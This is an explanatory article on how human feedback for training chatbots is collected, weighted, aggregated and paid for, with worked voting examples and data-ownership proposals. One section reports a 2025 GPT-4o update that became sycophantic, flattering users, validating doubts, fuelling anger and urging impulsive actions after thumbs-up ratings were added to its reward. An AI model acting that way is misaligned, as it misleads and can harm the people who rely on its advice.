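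The French government runs a comparison site, compar:IA, which gives visitors free use of 104 models. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues report in *compar:IA* (2026) that it collected more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026. The site doesn't collect visitors' age, education or occupation. This protects their privacy, but nobody can measure how far voters differ from the French public or reweight their votes to correct for it. The researchers expect a skew toward people already interested in AI or digital tools. A later release, described in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), has 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions, so visitors didn't react to roughly two-thirds of the turns.

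### Chats that companies use by default

Commercial chatbots collect far more conversations than any of these projects. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this an implicit data exchange, in which people get a free or subsidized service and the company gets rights to their data through its terms of service. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared privacy policies and found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all appeared to train on users' chats by default.

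Companies revise these policies often. At the end of 2025, the rules for personal accounts on four major services were as follows.

| Service | Default | How a user could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI could train on chats | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat |
| Claude | Anthropic asked users to choose, with the switch preset to allow training | Switch it off |
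| Gemini | Google could use adults' chats | Switch off the activity setting, or use a temporary chat |
| Meta AI | Meta could use conversations with the assistant | File an objection in the European Union; Americans had no equivalent switch |

By default, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not train on business customers' conversations. If a lawyer's firm paid for the service, her chats at work therefore stayed out of the training data, but her questions at home could be included. When a user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training.

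None of these companies appears to publish how many users opt out or who those users are. The number is probably small, since Lawenda found that few site owners opted out when they had to take the step themselves. A small number would not distort the data much. For example, if 10 percent of users opt out, and 60 percent of them hold a view that 40 percent of the other users hold, the view's share falls from 42 percent of all users to 40 percent of those who remain.

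A more serious problem is that a chat is weak evidence of what the user believes. If a schoolteacher who favors immigration asks for the best case against it to use in a class debate, her request looks the same as one from someone who opposes immigration.

### How a few people come to supply most of the ratings

Self-selection decides who gives anything at all, and unequal activity then decides how much each person counts. Suppose that 5 of a chatbot's 100 users rate an answer every day and the other 95 rate one a month. In a 30-day month, the five supply this share of the ratings:

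**(5 × 30) / (5 × 30 + 95 × 1) = 150 / 245 ≈ 0.61**

If 80 percent of the daily raters' picks favor blunt answers, and 40 percent of everyone else's do, the average user favors bluntness 42 percent of the time, but 64 percent of the ratings favor it. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn the opposite of what most users prefer. The developer can reduce the problem by limiting how many ratings it uses from each person, though no limit can recover the views of people who never rate. With a limit of four a month, the five daily raters supply 17 percent of the ratings, and the share favoring bluntness falls to 47 percent.

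Real voting is similarly lopsided. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The most active 1 percent of voters cast 22 percent of them, or about 70 votes each, while everyone else averaged 2.5. These figures are approximate because the site identifies voters by network address, so a whole university might count as one voter, and a person who votes at home and at work might count as two.

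This inequality matters more because heavy users seem to differ from occasional users in more than experience. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who went on to use Copilot heavily made more complex and professional requests from the start, and that individuals changed their habits very little over six months. The study tracked what people asked for and did not measure their values, but it gives little reason to treat heavy users as representative of the rest.

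### What happened when ChatGPT learned from thumbs-up ratings

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week after the release, the company wrote that the model had flattered users, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

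The update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The update had done well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and decided to go ahead, which it later described as the wrong decision.

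A simple example shows how adding a second reward can reverse a model's behavior. Suppose the main reward model scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while the thumbs-based reward scores it two points above. If the developer multiplies the thumbs-based reward by *w* before adding it, the flattering answer's total lead is

**2w − 1**

Suppose also that the model starts out flattering 20 percent of the time, and that β, the weight of the drift penalty, is 0.25. With the same user ratings, training cuts flattery to about 3 percent if *w* is 0.25 and raises it to about 65 percent if *w* is 0.75.

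OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical update that left out the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused. Its account does support the narrower conclusion that people's sincere approval of an answer can be a poor guide to what they value. Someone who has just written a weak business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and give the answer a thumbs-up, then wish a month later that the assistant had warned them. The rating records only the first reaction. Developers could learn about the later one by asking a sample of users to judge the same advice again after they have acted on it.

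Approval is also an unstable measure because people's standards change. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of models that stayed fixed, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers. When voters chose a winner in 2024, however, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

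A thumbs-down from 2024 may not mean the same thing as one from 2023. The meaning of a choice between two answers seems more stable, so collecting choices instead of thumbs ratings would make the data easier to compare over time. It would not prevent sycophancy, because people can also prefer the more flattering of two answers.

### Whether payment spoils the gift

The best-known argument against paying donors concerns blood. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. He argued that payment discourages people who want to help others and attracts people who need money and so have a reason to hide an illness. The economist Kenneth Arrow questioned the first claim in 1972, asking why a person's wish to give blood should weaken because others can sell theirs.

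In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson found partial support for Titmuss in a Swedish experiment. They invited people to take the health examination required of new donors and offered some of them about $7. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent agreed when offered the money, and 53 percent agreed when they could give it to charity. Men's willingness did not differ significantly between the groups.

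Evidence from real blood drives mostly suggests the opposite. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross drives and found that rewards brought in more donors without increasing the share who were ineligible to give, although many of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive. *Blood Donations and Incentives* (Goette and Stutzer) reports a field experiment with more than 10,000 previous donors in Switzerland, in which the offer of a lottery ticket increased donations, particularly among less motivated people. These rewards were gifts and tickets, so the results don't show what a cash wage would do.

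The comparison between blood and data fails in two ways. No test can establish whether a rating reflects the rater's own opinion, as a laboratory test can for disease in blood, so Titmuss's worry about quality is more serious for ratings. On the other hand, a developer who wants a model to reflect a population needs ratings from all parts of it, whereas a patient who needs blood doesn't care about the donor's politics. If payment brings in people who would never have volunteered, as the lottery tickets did, that is a strong reason to pay, even if some enthusiasts stop contributing.

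There is less research on data donors themselves, and much of it concerns recognition instead of money. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) describes an experiment that gave a purely symbolic award to randomly chosen newcomers on the German-language Wikipedia. They were about 20 percent more likely to remain active the following month. Halfway through their project, Aya's organizers introduced a quality score that rewarded people for turning short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Contributions increased, and answers became noticeably longer. Aya had no comparison group, but the timing suggests that unpaid contributors respond to points much as paid ones respond to a bonus.

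In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) distinguish financial, social and intrinsic motives, and observe that social rewards such as reputation depend on attribution. OpenAssistant could offer this reward by publishing the names of volunteers who wanted credit. WildChat and compar:IA promised anonymity, so they had to rely on the free service and on visitors' curiosity or goodwill.

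### Whether unpaid data is more sincere

Termignon and colleagues argue that the lack of pay, rankings and badges on compar:IA supports reading its votes as spontaneous public engagement. They have a point, since an unpaid voter can't earn more per hour by skimming, has no client to please, and has little reason to paste the question into another chatbot.

Unpaid contributors can still have reasons to answer carelessly or insincerely. The French digital-skills platform Pix has added compar:IA to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through the course in 2026. A student who votes because the course requires it may click on anything to finish. The researchers also acknowledge that some visitors don't read both answers, and that others type short test questions instead of asking what they want to know. On OpenAssistant, many of a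 contributor's points depended on how other users ranked her replies. A volunteer who cared about the leaderboard therefore had a reason to write what others would like, as does a paid rater whose bonus depends on matching her colleagues.

What people reveal also depends on who they expect to see it. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on several collections. It flagged 6.05 percent of users' messages in WildChat, where people agreed to publication in advance and stayed anonymous. It flagged 0.16 percent in ShareGPT, which *Trust No Bot* (2024) describes as conversations that users opted to share. The two services attracted different people, so self-censorship can't explain the whole gap. Still, anyone choosing which chats to post has an obvious reason to leave out the embarrassing ones. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser extension that collects its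 users' chats for an open dataset but lets them withhold any conversation with a "do not share" button.

What people chose to publish on ShareGPT may be closer to their considered judgment than what they typed anonymously in WildChat, even if they had less reason to pretend in WildChat. A person who asks an anonymous chatbot for a violent story shows what she wanted to read that evening, but that is weak evidence of how she thinks a chatbot should treat other people.

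No published experiment appears to have compared paid and unpaid ratings from similar people doing the same task. The claim that unpaid data is more sincere is therefore unproven in general, though plausible for votes on a site like compar:IA. Even if every OpenAssistant volunteer had been perfectly honest, the data would still have come mostly from young men. A developer who wants the views of a whole population will usually do better to pay a representative sample. Donated conversations are more useful for finding out what people ask, so that the sample has realistic questions to judge.

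## Combining judgments that conflict

Even a perfectly representative panel of raters will disagree, so a developer training one model needs an aggregation rule, which combines their judgments into one training signal. Two developers could collect the same judgments from the same people, apply different rules, and get models that answer differently.

Suppose raters rank three answers to the question of whether their country should admit more immigrants. Answer A argues for admitting more, B sets out both sides, and C declines to answer. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C. The other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, because they prefer no answer to a one-sided one.

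### Majority votes

A wins a majority vote, since 60 percent put it first. It also wins if the developer holds a separate vote on each pair, because 60 percent prefer it to B and 60 percent prefer it to C.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent developers take such votes on each pair before they train a reward model. The data then records only that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, as it would if every rater had agreed with the 60 percent.

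Majority votes discard a lot of real disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets that found disagreement in over 30 percent of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to error alone. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, at first included only the average of five people's scores, but its creators later released each person's, so anyone can now combine the same judgments using a different rule.

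Majority preferences can also be circular. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. For such cases, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average. Here the model would give each answer a third of the time. In the 60/40 example, it would always give A.

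### Why pooled comparisons act like a Borda count

A developer can instead keep every rating and train the reward model on all of them together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer earns a point from each voter for every other answer it beats:

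- **A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2**
- **B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4**
- **C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4**

B wins, although most raters prefer A to B.

This happens because a reward model gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can reproduce these raters' choices. A must score higher than B to match the 60 percent who prefer A to B. But everyone prefers B to C, while only 60 percent prefer A to C, which requires B to score higher than A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 above A, and A about 1.24 above C. The reward model then predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, although 60 percent chose A.

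Although the predictions for single pairs are wrong, each answer's predicted wins add up to the correct total. B's predicted wins are 0.58 against A and 0.82 against C, which add up to its Borda score of 1.4. The best fit always matches these totals, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

A Borda count favors answers that few people strongly object to, which may be what a developer wants on a divisive subject. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Using a Borda count is still a choice about whose preferences prevail, and a developer can make that choice without noticing by leaving the training software's default in place.

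The result also depends on which candidates the raters saw. Without the refusal, A would beat B by 60 to 40. If raters compare randomly drawn pairs, A scores higher when refusals make up less than a fifth of the candidates, and B does when they make up more. The outcome can therefore reverse if the model that generates the candidates refuses more often, even if no rater changes her mind.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real reward models score every answer with the same set of internal numbers, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where this makes a simple reward model prefer an answer that every rater ranked lower. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a further exception, in which standard preference learning follows the majority when a single person labels each comparison. This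 guarantee is weaker if the "majority" on a comparison is only the person who judged it.

### Averaging ratings

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If raters score each answer from 0 to 10, the developer can average the scores, and either answer can win under the same rankings, depending on the scores.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 percent care a lot | 10 | 4 | 2 | |
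| The 40 percent care little | 5 | 7 | 6 | |
| **Average** | **8.0** | **5.2** | **3.6** | **A** |
| The 60 percent care little about A over B | 8 | 7 | 2 | |
| The 40 percent care a lot | 0 | 9 | 6 | |
| **Average** | **4.8** | **7.8** | **3.6** | **B** |

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for their studies. If a paragraph on the grants costs 80 percent of users one point each and gains the other 20 percent ten points each, including it raises the average by 1.2 points. But 80 percent of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so a model trained on them will stop mentioning the grants.

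Better training can't fix this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average ratings from comparisons alone. Asking each rater for more comparisons can help. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong opposing views. Averaging is also risky because it gives the most influence to whoever reports the most extreme feelings, sincerely or not.

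### When misreporting pays

In the Borda example, the 60 percent can make A win by falsely ranking B last. The scores then become A 1.2, C 1.0 and B 0.8. A wins even if only a little over a third of them do this.

If the 40 percent expect this, they can falsely rank C first, since they prefer even a refusal to A. C then scores 1.4 and wins, although every rater actually prefers B to C.

Whether lying is advantageous depends partly on how strongly the developer trains the assistant towards high scores. The table assumes that the assistant starts out giving the three answers equally often. As before, β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from that starting point.

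| Rankings | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| The 60 percent rank B last | 1 | 43% | 25% | 33% |
| Honest | ¼ | 23% | 77% | 0% |
| The 60 percent rank B last | ¼ | 69% | 8% | 23% |

When β is 1, lying gets the 60 percent a few more A answers but many more refusals. If they value each step in their ranking equally, lying leaves them worse off than telling the truth, but it would leave them better off if β were a quarter.

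This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that under certain conditions standard preference learning gives raters no reason to lie. In their setting, the finished model chooses between two options at a time, picking each with the probability that the reward model predicts, and is not trained further to maximize the reward score. Falsely reporting a preference for C over B would then only make the model choose C over B more often, which the 60 percent don't want.

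Real raters would also need a motive to rate strategically and some knowledge of the developer's rule for combining judgments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand that rule. A contractor who sees two answers at a time, and whose pay depends on agreeing with the developer, has little reason to do so. An organized group of users with a political cause has much more reason, particularly on a public site where anyone can vote.

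### What it costs to resist manipulation

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that, with three or more options, people can manipulate nearly any reasonable voting rule unless a single voter decides the outcome. The theorem doesn't establish how hard the manipulation would be.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what one rater can do by misreporting their preferences when a developer maximizes the raters' total satisfaction. In one of their examples, adapted here to chatbot answers, one rater cares only about directness and another only about caution. The first answer has half a unit of directness and half a unit of caution, while the second has three-quarters of a unit of directness and no caution. If both raters report honestly, the first answer wins by 1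 to 0.75. If the rater who cares about directness also claims to dislike caution as much as the other likes it, their reports on caution cancel out, and the second answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

They also proved that, in the worst case, a rule that removes every incentive for raters to lie achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction, where *k* is the number of raters. With a hundred raters, that is at most 1 percent.

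As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each quality. Suppose five raters want an answer's level of caution to be 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and each wants the result as close as possible to her own number. The average is 6, and the rater who wants 8 can raise it to 6.4 by reporting 10. The median stays at 6 whatever number above 6 she reports. Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates contain errors. The researchers prove an upper limit on that incentive, but halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons from each rater. The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each quality independently, which is doubtful for directness and caution. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) also recommends the median, but proves that when questions are linked in certain ways, no rule can prevent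 manipulation while meeting a few basic standards of fairness and consistency.

Another approach is to answer each question as a randomly chosen rater would. In the example, the assistant would give A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and a rater couldn't gain by misreporting because only her first choice counts. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss in average satisfaction has no limit in the worst case. That case resembles the Pell Grant example, where most people mildly prefer one answer and a few badly need the other. The loss was limited in the four sets of real judgments they examined, which included judgments from 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset, but the rule left some of those raters worse off than if the model had picked an answer at random.

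*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets close to these proportions without data on who made which comparison. It scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it in its worst head-to-head comparison, then gives the answers in proportion to their scores. A scores 60 percent, B scores 40, and C scores 0 because nobody prefers C to B. If the 60 percent who prefer A to B falsely rank B last, C's score rises to 40 percent and A's share of the answers falls.

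| Rule | Result with honest rankings | Result if the 60 percent rank B last |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A | A |
| Borda count | B | A |
| Copy a random rater | A 60%, B 40% | A 60%, B 40% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | A 60%, B 40% | A 43%, B 29%, C 29% |

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When they simulated misreporting by one group of raters, standard preference learning raised the chance of recommending that group's favorite by an average of 6.1 percentage points. One version of their rule limited the gain to less than 0.1 points. But people preferred the films recommended by the most proportional version to a randomly chosen film only 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for standard preference learning. In tests on a small language model with realistic prompts, the proportional version performed less than one percentage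 point worse, but the answers became only somewhat more proportional. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences in those tests.

All the evidence about manipulation here comes from proofs and simulations. Until someone measures how often real raters lie to influence a model, most developers will probably gain more from correcting who supplies the ratings than from guarding against manipulation.

### How sourcing sets the weights

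When a developer pools comparisons, paying per label gives more influence to people who work fast or have many free hours, and voluntary rating gives more influence to the most enthusiastic users.

The winner can change when some people complete more comparisons than others. If each member of the 60 percent completes 1.5 times as many comparisons as each of the others, the group supplies 69 percent of the data. A's Borda score rises to 1.38, B's falls to 1.31, and A wins. The developer can avoid this by giving each person the same total weight.

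Weights can also correct the balance between groups. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) borrows the standard method from opinion polling:

**weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the ratings**

Suppose a group makes up 30 percent of the target population but supplies 10 percent of the ratings. Each of its ratings gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, and each of the other ratings gets 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78. If 80 percent of the group's ratings and 40 percent of the others favor an answer, weighting raises support for that answer from 44 percent to 52 percent, giving it a majority.

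The correction makes the result less precise, because it relies heavily on a few ratings. With 1,000 independent ratings, the standard estimate of the equivalent number of equally weighted ones is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

**1,000² / (100 × 3² + 900 × 0.78²) ≈ 690**

The developer loses nearly a third of the ratings it paid for. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes this as a modest loss in exchange for removing bias, provided the population figures are correct and no group's sample is too small.

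Weighting can't help a group that supplied no ratings, because there are no opinions to weight. A developer could merge the group with a similar one, but would then be assuming that the two agree.

Weighting can also make the estimate less accurate if the people who take part differ from the rest of their group. Suppose only a tenth of the group would agree to rate answers, and 80 percent of them favor the answer, compared with 30 percent of the others. True support in the group is then 35 percent, and if the other groups' ratings are representative, true support in the whole population is 38.5 percent. The unweighted figure of 44 percent was closer to that than the weighted 52 percent, because weighting tripled the influence of an unusual minority. The developer can't detect this error from the ratings alone and would have to persuade some of the people who declined to take part, perhaps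 by paying them more, and see whether their judgments differ.

### Alternatives to one combined signal

Some researchers would rather keep the disagreement than settle it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating conflict. They used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. When the researchers instead scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13 percent, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. This scoring method would also penalize any answer that divides people, even one the majority finds very valuable. In the immigration example, it would favor B over A.

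A developer can also train a separate model for each group, giving A to the 60 percent and B to the rest. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that sort raters by demographics or by their choices. Demographic groups are a poor basis for this because their members disagree so much. Sorting by choices should give people a model that suits them better, but the developer then needs several judgments from each user before it knows which model to offer.

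A single answer can present several views instead of choosing between them. In the immigration example, though, that is answer B, which the 60 percent ranked second, so this policy gives the 40 percent the answer they prefer. The policy may also fail in conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models tend to drift towards a view once the user has stated it. A model could present both sides to someone who asks a neutral question but mostly agree with someone who opens by complaining about immigrants.

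Personalization goes further and adapts the model to each user. Its methods usually learn a few common patterns of preference from everyone's data, then estimate each person's mix of them from a handful of choices. Halpern and colleagues report the main objection, that people would encounter fewer challenges to their beliefs. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether raters have preferences stable enough to adapt to. Personalization also can't settle decisions that affect other people. Wojtowicz and colleagues include the allocation of donated kidneys among their examples. If two patients need the same kidney, only one can receive it, even if each patient's model would award it to them.

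## Deciding who owns data and how to pay for it

An aggregation rule determines how much each contributor's judgment counts, but not whether contributors could refuse to give it or what they should get in return. Suppose a crawler copied the schoolteacher's blog post on immigration, a chatbot company trains on her questions by default, and a vendor once paid her to rate answers for an afternoon. She earned money only from the ratings. Under five main proposals, she would also be paid for the post and the questions, but the proposals differ on who owes her the money and what it is for.

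| Proposal | Who receives the money | Who pays | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data as labour | Anyone whose activity produces useful data | The platform or developer that uses it | A wage, set by bargaining or by an estimate of what the data adds |
| Individual property rights | The person whose behavior produced the data | Every firm that buys a copy | A price for each sale |
| Royalties by measured contribution | Authors and other contributors | The developer | Each contributor's estimated effect on the model |
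| Compulsory licence with a central fund | Copyright holders | Every developer that trains on their works | A fee fixed by law, divided by a formula |
| Equal dividend | Every resident | AI companies, through a tax | The same amount for everyone |

### Data as labour

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that internet companies should pay people for the data they supply. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl took up the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). Lanier and Weyl also wrote *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* with Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues. The paper argues that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of consumption that they may collect and keep, when they should treat it as work. Its examples of this work include tagging a friend in a photo, telling Alexa to skip a song and reviewing a barbershop. Lanier,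 Weyl and their co-authors also want regulators to consider a "minimum data wage".

Their explanation for why nobody pays such a wage today is buyer power. A company that is one of very few buyers can pay workers less than they add, because they have nowhere else to go. In the textbook version,

**wage = value of the work × ε / (1 + ε)**

where ε is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the amount of work rises when pay rises by 1 percent. If ε is 5, workers get 83 percent of what they add. If it is 0.5, they get a third. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite experiments with randomly varied pay on Mechanical Turk that put ε well below 1. Their own unfinished work on a Microsoft program, which gave people loyalty points for searching with Bing, found even smaller values. Posner and Weyl conclude that buyer power may be holding data wages at zero, or more precisely at the value of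 the free services people get in return.

They also expect payment to improve the data. People rarely do professional work for nothing, so free data covers what people buy and watch much more than how they do their jobs. Companies then pay crowdworkers with little knowledge of a task to label what an expert could have explained. Developers have since moved partway towards the proposal by hiring professionals through firms such as Mercor. They pay these professionals for new work but still pay ordinary users nothing for their chats.

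Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft when they wrote the paper. The paper openly suggests that Microsoft might gain if users thought of themselves as producers, since Google and Facebook depended more on free data. This possible gain is a reason to want evidence on buyer power from someone else, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What ownership achieves when many firms can use the same data

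A second group of proposals would make data the property of the person who produced it. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) makes the strongest economic case for this. Its argument rests on data being non-rival, meaning many people can use it at once without using it up.

Suppose ten hospitals each have a million scans and train software to detect cancer. If they share their scans, each program learns from ten million instead of one million, without anyone taking another scan. Jones and Tonetti estimated from image-recognition studies that error rates are proportional to the number of images raised to the power −0.08. At that rate, ten times the data means about 17 percent fewer errors.

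Firms that own data have a reason not to share it, because a rival could use it to replace them. Consumers don't face that risk, and they earn more by selling their data to many firms. Jones and Tonetti modeled an economy with these motives and compared four arrangements. Welfare in their example combines consumption with the value people put on privacy.

| Arrangement | Share of data that reaches other firms | Welfare compared with the best possible |
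|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own data | 13% | 92.5% |
| The law bans data sales | 0% | 39.6% |

Jones and Tonetti warn that these figures illustrate the model and don't describe the American economy. The ban does so badly mainly because each firm can then learn only from its own customers.

Consumers gain in this model because more firms use their data, and hardly at all from being paid for it. Firms know that their customers can resell the data, so they raise prices to capture that income. Under the paper's formulas, prices in the example rise by about 4.8 percent, which is exactly what consumers earn from their data. This weakens the case for ownership as a source of income. Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, acknowledge that Tesla's customers would pay more for their cars if they could sell their driving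 data to other companies.

The result also depends on consumers being unable to promise their data to a single firm. If a chatbot company could demand exclusive rights as a condition of service, most users would probably accept, and the data would stay where it is now. Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) points out that freedom to choose means little when people need a service to get by. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The definition does have exceptions because, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, overuse can spoil some data. A set of test questions, for instance, is worth much less once developers have trained on it.

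For a developer who wants to reflect a particular population, a larger gap is that the model treats every firm's data as equally useful. It can therefore show that more data would circulate under consumer ownership, but not whose data that would be.

### Why one person's data sells cheaply

If people owned their data, many would get very little for it. One reason, according to Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) in *Too Much Data*, is that a person who shares her data also reveals something about people like her, so they protect less of their privacy by refusing to share theirs.

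Their example has a platform and two users. The platform would pay up to 1 to know everything relevant about either user. User 1 values her privacy at 0.5, and User 2 values hers much more, say at 3. If their data were unrelated, the platform would buy User 1's data for 0.5 and User 2 would keep hers, which is the best outcome for all three together.

Now let their data have a correlation of ρ. Once one user has sold, the platform already knows a share ρ² of what it could learn about the other. By holding out, the other user protects only the rest, so the lowest price she will accept is

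**value of her privacy × (1 − ρ²)**

With ρ at 0.9, that is 19 percent of the full value. User 1 will sell for about 0.10 and User 2 for 0.57, and the platform does best by buying from both. It pays 0.67 in total for information worth 2 to it, while the users lose privacy they value at 3.5. As ρ approaches 1, both prices fall to almost nothing. An observer who looked only at the prices would wrongly conclude that neither user cared about privacy.

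Acemoglu and colleagues prove that competition between platforms doesn't correct this and may make it worse. In practice, people do give up their friends' data for very little. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey in which most of the MIT students were willing to hand over three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza.

Acemoglu and colleagues think that people sell too much data, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model consumers sell slightly too little. The papers differ partly because Jones and Tonetti leave out what one person's data reveals about another. Neither paper is about language models. A platform that sells advertising wants to predict what a particular person will buy, but a developer training an assistant seldom needs to know about any one person.

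A developer will still pay less for data that resembles what it already has. If it has 10,000 posts by teachers who favor immigration, one more adds almost nothing, and the developer can also use free public collections. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues reply that the value of data may decline only slowly, because larger collections let models take on harder tasks. Even if that is true of the whole collection, each teacher's post could remain nearly worthless.

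As one remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary process each person's data to remove whatever it reveals about others before the platform sees it. This would protect those other people's privacy, but it would work badly for a developer interested in values. A developer who wants to know what Brazilian teachers think needs the information that teachers' answers have in common, which the intermediary would have removed.

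Buyers also have trouble telling what they are buying. The inspection problem in licensing whole archives, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox, also applies to one person's diary. Suppose half the diaries on offer are genuine and worth $10 each to a developer, and chatbots wrote the other half, which are worth nothing. A developer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $5 for each. If people with genuine diaries want at least $7, they leave the market and only the fakes remain. Even a developer who reads every diary can't tell from the text whether the seller had the right to sell it.

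Oderinwale and Kazlauskas hope that standards will eventually solve this, as official grades did for grain. But data is harder to grade than wheat, which is equally good for any miller, because the value of a diary depends on what the developer already has. An independent tester would come closer to solving the problem by trying the data on the buyer's model and reporting only the result. The cost would make sense for a publisher's archive but not for one person's diary.

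### Dividing the money by contribution

Royalties by measured contribution would avoid bargaining over each sale. The developer would set aside part of its revenue and divide it according to how much each person's data improved the model. The usual way to define that share is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages this over every possible order:

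**Shapley value of contributor i = average over all orders of [value of the group with i − value of the group just before i joins]**

Suppose Ana and Ben both hold view X and Chloe holds view Y. A buyer wants a model that can express as many views as possible and pays 1 for each view covered.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
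| Ana, Chloe, Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **1** |

Ana and Ben can each supply view X. Whichever of them joins first supplies it and the other adds nothing, so they split the payment. Chloe supplies something new no matter when she joins.

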